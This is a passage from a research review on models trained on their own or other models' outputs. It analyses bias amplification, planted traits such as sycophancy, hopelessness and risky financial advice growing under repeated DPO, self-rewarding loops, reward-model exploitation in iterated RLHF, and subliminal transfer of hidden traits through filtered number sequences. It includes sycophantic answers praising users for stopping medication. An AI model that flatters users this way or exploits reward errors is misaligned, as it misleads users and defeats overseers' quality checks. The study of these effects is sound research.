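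The researchers tried restarted and continued training, and two ways of generating the biographies. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography and completed it, so people had written nearly half of the average text. In few-shot generation, the model received three human-written biographies and wrote an entire new one.

Their main measure is the equal-opportunity gap. The model reads a biography and chooses between the person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, the researchers subtract the percentage of women whose profession the model gets right from the percentage of men. The overall gap is

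√(average of (men's rate − women's rate)² over the 28 professions).

The table shows this gap in percentage points. "Start" is the model trained once on the human biographies, and the last row is a control model that kept training on them. The starting model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would give 25%.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU score |
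|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarted, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |

In the continued run with seeded generation, the gap grew from 13.2 to 19.4 points. The model started out 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones and ended up 43 points better. Its score on SOFA, a test of how much a model's probabilities for stereotyped statements vary with the group they mention, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. But on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical alternative, the figure fell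 from 57.8% to 55.6%.

In the continued run with few-shot generation, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned to 13.5. This seems more reassuring, but by then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. A model can also close the gap by giving nearly everyone the same answer. For attorneys, the difference between men and women fell from 44 points in the second round to almost zero in the fifth, which may have happened more because the model had degraded than because it had become fairer.

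The control, trained only on human text, gives the best evidence that synthetic text caused the growing gap, because its own gap never rose above the starting value. It still lost general knowledge, scoring 34.6% on MMLU after four extra rounds on human biographies, compared with 33.8% at the same point in the continued seeded run. Repeated training on biographies can therefore explain nearly all of the seeded run's loss of knowledge up to then, but not its wider gap.

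The same control, training on human text, weakens some of the other evidence. Proskurina and colleagues also report a growing gap in how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies. The gap went from −0.093 to −0.106 in the continued seeded run, but it went to −0.103 on human text, so synthetic text added very little. They report no SOFA scores for the control, so it is unclear how much of the doubling came from extra training.

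Their claim that bias rises before quality falls is only partly true. They point out that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continued seeded run, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and text like a model's own output is easier for it to predict. Perplexity also fell in the GPT-2 news experiment while the articles were breaking down into repetition. MMLU scores are a better measure of quality, and they fell by 10 points in the continued seeded run and by more than 17 in the few-shot run. In the seeded run, the gap grew most in round 4, when the MMLU score had already fallen by almost 7 points.

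Restarted training supports the claim better. With seeded generation, the gap widened by more than 4 points in the first round while the MMLU score didn't change. By the end of the two restarted runs, MMLU scores had dropped by only 3 to 5 points. A developer who tracked only general ability could well have missed the wider gap.

Proskurina and colleagues also conclude that restarting weakens the effect, but their results support this only for seeded generation, where the gap peaked at 18.3 with restarting and 20.4 without it. With few-shot generation, the restarted run had a higher peak (19.7 compared with 18.8) and a much higher final value. Nearly all of the increase in the restarted seeded run came in the first round, so it looks more like a move to a new level than steady growth.

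Small differences between these runs mean little, because the paper reports one run for each set-up and the gap for a single profession could swing widely between rounds. In the continued seeded run, the gap for physicians was 5 points in round 3, 44 in round 4 and 12 in round 5. The overall measure squares each difference, so a few professions can dominate it. Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the average squared difference in the same run.

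### Starting with more or less bias

The amount of bias in a seed set might affect what happens later. When Taori and Hashimoto changed how far dogs outnumbered the other classes in their pictures, the skew remained about as stable as before. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, used three sets of 50 seed instructions with low, medium and high levels of gender bias. The instructions included, for example, a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, wrote five new instructions from each one, then five from each of those, until the third step produced 6,250 per set. No model trained on the results, so the experiment tests only how text drifts when a model keeps prompting itself.

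The researchers measured bias in two main ways. First, they converted each instruction into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted the instruction as biased if it was clearly closer to the typical male-associated seed than to the female one, or the reverse. Second, they counted how often gendered instructions paired a pronoun with a stereotypical occupation.

| Seed set | Closeness in meaning, seed → third step | Stereotyped pairings, seed → third step |
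|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 8.0% → 10.9% | 20.0% → 34.2% |
| Medium bias | 18.0% → 13.4% | 46.7% → 57.9% |
| High bias | 27.3% → 20.3% | 54.2% → 53.5% |

By the first measure, low bias rose and higher bias fell. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has its own level of bias, around 11 to 13%, and that text moves towards it from any starting point. This resembles the theory of iterated learning, in which a chain of learners returns to its prior. Bias by the second measure might also move towards a fixed level, but one of 50% or more. The medium set would then start above the model's own level by the first measure and below it by the second, which would explain why its bias fell by the first and rose by the second.

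The evidence for a fixed level is still weak. In the low-bias set, 8% is only four instructions, so chance in the choice of seeds could account for the rise. The high-bias set was still at 20% after three steps and had not reached the supposed level. The effect of one remedy also depended on the measure. Adding a gender-swapped version of each gendered instruction raised the first measure but reduced the bias of a simple classifier trained on the results by 91% on average.

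### When users respond to the model

People who get poor answers may stop using a model, and their questions then disappear from the data used to train its successor. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of feedback in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. "Performative" means that a deployed model changes the data it will later learn from.

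The study distinguishes two kinds of bias. Preference bias is a tendency to favour the content of an advantaged group, such as by continuing news stories in a right-leaning way. Disparate bias is a difference in how well a model performs for two groups. Here, it is the gap in accuracy between easy mathematics problems from Chinese school exams and hard ones from international olympiads.

No real users took part. In the news task, right-leaning articles were the advantaged group. The researchers cut the share of left-leaning prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds, regardless of the model's performance. One passage reverses the original proportions, but the tables imply a right-leaning majority. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 articles, half from each side, so an unbiased model should have leaned right about 50% of the time.

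Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, started at 55.9%. After three rounds of training on its own text, it reached 71.4% with continued training and 64.9% with restarted training. When the researchers instead used human-written articles in the same changing proportions, it reached 59.8% and 60.9%, respectively. Using human text removed three quarters of the rise under continued training but less than half under restarted training.

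Wang, Cai and colleagues generated the training text by plain sampling at a temperature of 1, so this growth didn't depend on beam search or a low temperature. For the test, they used the most likely continuations, which could exaggerate a slight bias. But in a run with another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the sampled training sets also became more biased from round to round.

One of the researchers' own comparisons casts doubt on their conclusion that user feedback speeds up the growth of preference bias under continued training. With Llama-2-7B, the right-leaning share ended at 70.6% in an ordinary loop that reused the same prompts, 74.0% when the proportion of left-leaning prompts fell, and 74.6% when the prompts were new each round but their proportions stayed constant. New prompts may therefore explain the faster growth, and the loss of left-leaning prompts seems to have added nothing.

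A more lopsided seed set didn't make the final model more biased either. When left-leaning articles made up 20% of the seed data instead of 40%, the first Llama-2 model leaned right 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.0%. But after three rounds with a falling share of left-leaning prompts, it reached only 69.3%, while the lineage with the more balanced seed set reached 74.0%. The researchers suggest that a model which already favours the majority has less room to shift. That could explain the smaller rise, but not why this lineage ended up less biased. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers still lack experiments that connect imbalances in data to biases in models across all stages of training. Given results like these, a developer can't predict a later model's skew from the skew of its seed set.

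Preference bias also grew in a task that measured whether models favour factual answers over creative ones. The raw scores lay between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is neutral. The researchers stretched them to fill a scale from 0 to 1, so the published curves look steeper than the underlying change. Keeping all earlier data held this bias close to its level with human text. In the news task, keeping earlier data only slowed the growth of bias, and it didn't help at all with Llama-2 under continued training. It had worked better in the earlier GPT-2 experiment, where the retained human articles were politically balanced.

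Disparate bias fell along with overall accuracy, which means that the models lost more of their ability on easy problems than on hard ones. Reducing the share of hard problems slowed the loss of ability in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but sped it up in the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Preference bias stayed roughly level when the researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with DPO, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For the news task, they built the pairs using only a measure of coherence. The right-leaning share went from 63.1% to 61.3% with continued training and to 62.5% with restarted training, and the text became more coherent. Selecting for coherence apparently did not push the models consistently further right. The researchers call these results preliminary, and a judge that favored one side's style could easily produce a different outcome.

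Another experiment mixed in text from a second model. When Qwen2.5-1.5B generated half of its training data and Llama-3.1-8B generated the rest, the right-leaning share under continued training still rose from 61.6% to 71.8%. When Qwen generated only a fifth, the share rose from 60.5% to 69.9% in the first round and then fell to 67.4%, still above its starting level.

### Reweighting the training data

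To reduce preference bias, Wang, Cai and colleagues select answers by a score and give the disadvantaged group more places in the training set. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and every answer receives the score

R = r₁ + 3r₂,

to which a developer can add further rules. Here r₁ measures fluency. In the news task, r₂ is +1 if the answer is similar enough to the way the human-written article really continued, and −1 if it isn't. The researchers use this similarity as a stand-in for political leaning, on the assumption that a continuation close to the original also keeps its politics.

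In the last news round, for example, 3,900 of the 5,000 prompts come from the advantaged group and 1,100 from the disadvantaged one. The method limits the advantaged group to a quarter of its own prompt count plus the other group's prompt count, or 975 + 1,100 = 2,075 places. The other 2,925 places go to the disadvantaged group, whose share rises from 22% to 58.5%. To fill them, the model writes seven answers to each of that group's prompts instead of four. The method takes the best answer to each of these prompts, then the second best, and fills the remaining places at random from the other answers.

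In the news task, this method reduced bias more than accumulation or any of three simpler ways of selecting answers by score. This was true under both restarted and continued training. In the task on factual and creative answers, accumulation did better.

The method requires a developer to know in advance which group the model increasingly disfavors, and to have human text to compare with the answers. News articles provide that text because each one has a real continuation. A company whose model writes both the questions and the answers would need another way to tell whether an answer had drifted.

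## Experiments on behaviours planted in the first model

The bias experiments mostly followed tendencies that the models already had, such as GPT-2's tendency to write few left-leaning articles. To isolate the effect of the seed data, researchers can plant a behaviour that the original model lacks or rarely shows, then follow it from round to round. Roe and colleagues did this with seven behaviours in the most direct test so far of whether a seed flaw grows. They concluded that repeated fine-tuning is "mostly idempotent". An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, as when rounding 3.7 gives 4 and rounding 4 gives 4 again. Training on seed data gave a model a trait, and later rounds usually left the trait where it was or weakened it, except in preference training.

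### Seven traits and a score

The seven traits are sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, "misalignment" (seeded with risky financial advice), pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and two stranger traits, "lucky" and "bliss". A sycophantic seed answer praises a user's decision to replace all their books with rocks. A "lucky" answer tells someone short of time that a "golden thread" will guide them, and a "bliss" answer tells a lonely user that they are part of a living myth.

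For each model and trait, Roe and colleagues chose the number of seed examples by searching for the smallest number that took the seed model (the model trained on the seed data) past each of five scores: 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. In one sycophancy case, 14 examples were enough to pass 20, and only four more were enough to pass 80.

For each trait, the models answered 12 questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. To capture the judge's uncertainty, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, probabilities of 0.4 for 75, 0.3 for 80 and 0.2 for 70 gave a score of 75.6. A trait counted as growing if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from round 4 onwards, even if it later fell back.

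Twelve questions can't cover all the ways a trait might appear, and some of them test something broader than the trait. For NVIDIA pessimism, the questions are about things like road trips and a lunch left in a hot car, and the judge scores general caution, so a sensible warning about the lunch could raise the score.

The 15-point rule compares each model with the seed model, not with the seed data. The seed examples are extreme, so a seed model that scores 30 has learned only part of what they contain. If a later model scores 60, the trait has grown under this rule but may still be weaker than in the seed examples.

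### Imitating the previous model

In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, which mostly used restarted training, each model learned from its predecessor's answers to questions about work, health and other everyday dilemmas. With Qwen3-4B, the lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each round added 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to zero by round 6. Two more examples of the trait should, if anything, strengthen it, so the reversal looks like chance.

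The bliss score was steadier when each round used more answers. With 250 or 1,000 answers a round, it stayed roughly level, and with enough seed data it persisted for 20 rounds without growing.

Sampling error could explain much of this difference. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait, and each new model exactly reproduces the proportion in its training data. After four rounds, the standard deviation of that proportion is about 18 percentage points with 30 answers a round and about 3 points with 1,000. Some lineages with small samples would therefore pass the 15-point threshold by chance, while others would lose the trait.

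Hopelessness and sycophancy grew in more of the small-sample runs. Qwen3-4B originally scored about 2 for hopelessness. With 14, 16 or 20 seed examples, some lineages reached scores between 83 and 99, while others with similar numbers fell back to the starting level. Passing on the weights through continued training changed which hopelessness runs grew but not the overall pattern, so growth remained unreliable when models only imitated their predecessors.

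Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate pre-training on web text at a small scale. They gave each model a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and let it write the rest. They tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents a round but stayed level or faded with 50. A version with continued training, on Qwen3-4B, produced no growth.

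Some of these 12 cases are more convincing than others. In one Qwen3-32B run, bliss appeared to grow slightly, but when the researchers read the answers, they could not tell whether it really had. Some of the document results held up when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, which suggests that those results were not due to luck alone.

### Repeating the successful runs

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers took settings in which a trait had grown and reran each with new random seeds, ten times with the original seed model and ten times with a newly trained one. With the original seed model, one lucky case grew again in 0 of 10 runs and one sycophancy case in 5 of 10. Neither grew in any run with the newly trained seed model. The table gives the full results, with restarted training except where noted.

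| Trait | Grew again, same seed model | Grew again, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 repeats. The other traits together grew again in only 7 of 110 runs, even though the researchers had picked settings that had already produced growth.

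Growth succeeded only once with retrained seed models, but this result is more informative about planting a trait than about what happens afterwards. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples took the seed model from the lowest threshold to the third. Because the margin was so small, many retrained seed models never picked up the trait, so the later rounds had nothing to strengthen. The results with the original seed model are a better guide to a lineage that already has a flaw, and they suggest that the risk depends heavily on the trait.

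### Preferring the newest model

DPO, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, gave much more consistent growth. Roe and colleagues planted each trait in Qwen3-4B with 100 pairs, in which the seed answer was chosen and the original model's answer was rejected. In every later round, the chosen answers came from the previous round's model and the rejected ones from the original model, regardless of content. The researchers describe this as a stylised version of users who consistently prefer the latest model.

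With continued training, the lucky trait grew in every main run that used 80 or more pairs a round. Bliss grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, but misalignment hardly rose. Some runs ended with an extreme form of the trait.

The lucky and bliss runs started at about the original model's score, so the seed pairs had barely changed the models' visible behaviour. A developer who tested for the trait after the first round would probably have found nothing, even though it grew later.

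When each round started again from the original model, lucky and misanthropy stayed close to their original levels. Longer and more aggressive training produced growth in only one restarted set-up, which combined a constant learning rate with a large data set in each round. In that set-up, the score stopped rising after the second round.

A short calculation helps to explain the difference. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the pairs is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer. DPO therefore moves the new model in the direction in which the model that wrote the chosen answers differs from the one that wrote the rejected answers.

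Let s be the difference between the latest model and the original in the log odds of showing a trait, log [p/(1 − p)]. Suppose each round of DPO moves the model it starts from by k times the difference between the chosen and rejected models. The chosen answers come from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so that difference is s. This gives

continued training: next s = s + k·s = (1 + k)·s

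restarted training: next s = 0 + k·s = k·s

The trait grows for any positive k under continued training, but only for k above 1 under restarted training. The table assumes that the original model shows the trait in 5% of answers, the seed model shows it in 10%, and k is 0.5. For comparison, a model that imitates its predecessor perfectly stays at 10%.

| Round | Imitation | Restarted DPO | Continued DPO |
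|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed model) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 14% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 22% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 70% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 94% |

Training by imitation stops strengthening a behaviour once the new model shows it as strongly as the previous model does. Training with the DPO rule continues to strengthen it past that level, because each round again rewards the difference from the original model.

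The calculation also shows why restarting may not always work. If training continued until the model fitted the pairs perfectly, k would equal 1/β, or 10 at a common setting of β = 0.1, and the trait would grow even with restarts. The restarted runs probably stayed level because each round was short, with a small learning rate and one pass over the data. The one exception used heavier training, which fits this explanation, but the calculation doesn't predict that growth would stop after the second round.

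The labelling rule largely determines the result, because it always favours the model with more of the trait. The researchers relaxed the rule slightly by taking the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of the original, and the "lucky" trait still grew reliably. But no user or judge compared the answers, so the experiment shows what happens under a steady preference for newer models, not how often people have that preference.

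Some of the growth may also have occurred because the model was still learning the behaviour in the seed pairs. Those pairs had little visible effect in one short round, and the later rounds kept training the same weights in the same direction. Roe and colleagues don't report a control model trained for just as long on the original 100 pairs. If such a model reached the same score, the later rounds would only have finished teaching the behaviour in the seed pairs.

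### Growth and coherence

Growth in the planted behaviours often damaged the writing. In the lucky run with 24 seed examples and 40 answers a round, the judge's score nearly reached the maximum, but by then the model wrote little except emojis associated with luck. In another run, a hopeless model kept repeating "I'm sorry". High scores for such output are weak evidence of how a usable model would behave.

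To detect this kind of damage, the researchers tracked the share of emojis, sentence length and two forms of perplexity. Ordinary perplexity can improve when a model repeats itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. They therefore also measured perplexity on short blocks with the earlier text removed, so that the repetition couldn't improve the score.

Roe and colleagues call the loss of coherence a natural deterrent, since a developer would be unlikely to release a model that answers in emojis. But in some of their sycophancy runs, the models stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for maxing out credit cards, stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. These models relied on stock praise, but a developer who checked only grammar and fluency could miss the problem. Sycophantic answers may also please the users whose ratings guide the next round of training.

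Continued DPO also did less damage. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high while lucky and bliss grew, although sentences became much shorter. One blissful answer reads "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The researchers also estimated how many plausible next tokens the models had to choose from. This number rose in the runs where lucky grew, so the models were not just repeating one phrase. It fell sharply in only three runs, all with low β and many pairs, and coherence collapsed in those runs too.

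### Sycophancy in a published training pipeline

No independent group seems to have repeated these DPO experiments. Blank and colleagues offer the best outside support for the contrast between imitation and preference training, though they studied only one round. They examined OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions.

The researchers selected 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They then had a simulated user object in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

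About half of the DPO pairs used Qwen3-32B for the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. The larger model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Training OLMo 3 to imitate the chosen answers in the full DPO data raised sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO did. The pairs contained no clear examples of giving way to an objecting user, so searching for such examples would not have revealed the problem.

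Across 15 pairings of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The same kind of difference drives growth in the DPO calculation, but here it came from a realistic pipeline instead of a planted trait. The results cover only models with seven or eight billion parameters and one form of sycophancy.

But preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3, another open model, the rate fell slightly after DPO on pairs that a GPT judge had selected from many models' answers. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy was mostly observational. That evidence could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training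 method, so the swapped labels make the causal case much stronger.

### Models that reward themselves

In a self-rewarding loop, the model being trained also judges which answers are better. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). After supervised training on human-written seed data, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers paired the best answer with the worst, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and used the newly trained model to write and score the next batch. This is continued training in which the model's own scores replace a fixed preference for newer answers.

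The model followed instructions better after each of two such rounds, and a small human evaluation found the same. Its answers also became 42% longer in the first round and another 64% longer in the second. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length correlates with estimated quality, so it may have contributed to the improvement. Training on pairs produced both the improvement and the extra length, whereas adding only highly rated answers as examples to imitate did not help. *AIPO* (2024) likewise found that repeated preference training on synthetic data improved performance but made excessive length worse.

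The scoring instructions work like a seed principle, because the same text guides the judge in every round. The judge awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before self-rewarding began, the model's rankings of answer pairs matched human rankings 65.1% of the time with these instructions. With instructions that described quality levels instead of adding up points, they matched only 26.6% of the time. A loop with those instructions would have trained the model towards answers that people usually ranked lower. The researchers did not run that loop or test the safety of the models they trained.

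Ordinary self-rewarding also slows itself down. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen and rejected answers became more alike as training went on. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between their quality scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds, leaving DPO little to learn from.

To keep the model improving, the researchers took rejected answers from the original model when its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst, and chosen answers from a newer model when its best answer scored higher. This raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding to 29.4%. The method resembles the DPO rule of Roe and colleagues, so that rule is less artificial than it first appears. However, the method still selects answers by quality, and the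 researchers did not measure whether unwanted traits grew as quality improved.

Other methods use no judge and reward the model for being confident or for agreeing with its own most common answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that such rewards strengthen the model's existing tendencies. If the model gives the same temperature formula in 60% of its attempts, rewarding the majority answer pushes that share towards 100%, whether the formula is right or wrong. Across the methods they tested, performance first rose and then fell, and the timing depended mainly on the original model. Performance did not collapse when the training set was small.

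*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to effects that training on one problem has on others. In the paper's theory and experiments, collapse is more likely when there are more training problems and when the starting model is less certain, while models that start out confident never collapse. A model that starts out confident in the wrong formula could therefore avoid collapse and still be wrong.

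### Flaws that come with better answers

A judge's preference for good writing can amplify a flaw if the answers containing the flaw are better written. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a habit of using a particular word and made the answers containing it better written than the others. Their judge, GPT-4.1, ranked answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it usually ranked the one without the word higher. Even so, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to nearly 100% under both DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

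A comparison records only which answer won, so training can reinforce the word even when the judge rewarded the answer's quality. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, choosing the best of several answers no longer increased the habit. The company's wrong temperature formula could spread this way if the seed answers that contained it were also the clearest. This is less likely for an isolated error in an otherwise ordinary answer.

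Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds of reinforcement learning. Each round started again from the initial model and used a reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The habit grew despite the restarts because the initial model already had it. In each of the first three rounds, the share of answers containing the word rose rapidly towards 100%. Growth slowed in the fourth round and was much weaker in the fifth. By then, many of the new comparisons were between two answers that both contained the word, so those comparisons no longer favoured it. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the researchers had tied quality to the habit.

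Restarting did help in an experiment where the starting model was sound and the flaws were in the reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model for four rounds, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model in each. These reward models approximated a larger one that stood in for human judges. Models restarted each round from the same supervised version were the most robust. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit errors in an early reward model, even when later reward models were more accurate. But restarting also discards useful learning, which they note limits how much a model can gain from further rounds.

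## Experiments on traits carried by data that never mentions them

If a company finds a flaw in its synthetic data, deleting every item that shows the flaw may not keep it out of a model trained on the rest. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that does not mention the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and in *Nature* in 2026.

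In their main experiment, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a user's request) told a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. The researchers trained a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the owl prompt. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than the original model did. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of how a student might answer if its teacher had been told to love cats.

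Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and written reasoning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which proposes a way to detect hidden traits without knowing them in advance, found it in eight more kinds of data, including lists of names and summaries of texts. Transfer is uneven. With summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost completely, but one for giraffes did not pass on at all. Students often also pick up related traits, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a search for one keyword can miss some of the transfer. For example, when Nief and colleagues' teacher preferred wolves, its students often named the wolverine.

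### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed through number sequences only if teacher and student came from the same original model, or from models that behaved very similarly. They also proved that if the two start with identical weights, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, can't make the student worse by the measure the teacher was trained on.

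A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its preference for owls equals a, and the next number it writes equals a + 2b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 0.1, so its numbers also rise by 0.1. The student starts with the original weights and is trained only to match those numbers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so b moves twice as far as a. To close the gap of 0.1, a rises by 0.02 and b by 0.04. The student's preference for owls is now slightly stronger, although its training data contained only numbers.

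The general argument has the same steps. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that gives each weight's effect on the outputs. Near the starting point, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jd. A small step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

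dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the training step never moves the student away from the teacher. The step leaves the student unchanged only if the teacher's new trait didn't affect those outputs.

The argument holds only if both models have the same J. If the student were a different model, its next number might equal −a + 2b. Matching the same numbers would then lower a by 0.02 and weaken the student's preference for owls.

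*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep pointing in the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher had three extra outputs that its training ignored. The student learned only to match those outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55.3% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

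In 78% of its steps, the student moved partly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average overlap was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But when the researchers removed this component at every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory for networks of this kind. In their account, each extra output carries more of the teacher's skill, and random noise works better than real images because it exercises more of the network. These student networks match the teacher's exact output values. The theory is a weaker guide for language models because they learn from tokens sampled from the teacher, which are a much noisier signal.

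### Ten rounds of number sequences

Most of this research stops after one round, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer praised owls. Each copy became the first teacher of a lineage, and only these first teachers trained on text about owls. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept only replies made of digits, spaces, commas, full stops and hyphens. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the remaining replies and wrote the next batch, which makes this restarted training with replacement.

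The researchers tested each model with 20 new questions that called for a choice of animal, such as the subject of a podcast episode, and collected three answers to each. A program counted the answers that mentioned owls, and a human annotator agreed with it on all 340 sampled answers. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The table combines results from the three lineages.

| Measure | First teacher | Round 1 | Round 10 |
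|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls, default system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Activation score, as a share of the teacher's | 100% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Answers that mention owls, no system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |

The largest drop came in the first round, the only one in which the type of training data changed, from text about owls to numbers. After that, mentions fell by about 10% a round on average, which is a copying factor of 0.9 for a trait that no training item mentions.

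The activation score measures what happens inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Vo and colleagues recorded these at the end of 20 separate prompts about animals, for each first teacher and for the original model. The average difference gives the direction in which owl training moved that teacher. To score a lineage, the researchers combined the directions of the other two teachers, so that no part of the yardstick came from the lineage under test. The score is

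v · (h_student − h_original),

where v is the combined direction, scaled to length 1, and h stands for each model's activations on the 20 test questions. A student that has not moved along this direction scores 0. The table gives the score for layer 24 of 28. The score was positive for every test question at every layer.

A positive score doesn't prove that a model prefers owls. In one extra lineage, the teacher failed to pass on the preference, but its students still scored 15 to 18% of their teacher's value. Comparison directions the researchers built only from prompts about dolphins also gave positive scores in the main lineages. A control lineage that began with an untreated copy of the model stayed close to zero, though it ran for only two rounds. The main lineages scored far above both controls, so the 57.5% probably reflects a remnant of the owl training, but some of it may be a general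 effect of learning from a fine-tuned teacher.

Qwen's default system prompt tells the model who made it and that it is a helpful assistant. With that prompt removed, the first teachers still mentioned owls in most answers, but only 2 of 180 answers did so at round 1 and none of 180 at round 10. The activation score at round 10 was still positive for every question, at about 27% of the first teachers' score under the same conditions.

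The students had trained with the default prompt in place, which probably explains why they didn't show the trait without it. Nief and colleagues saw the same pattern after a single round. In one set-up, a student trained with the default prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. When they switched off the student's training only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared.

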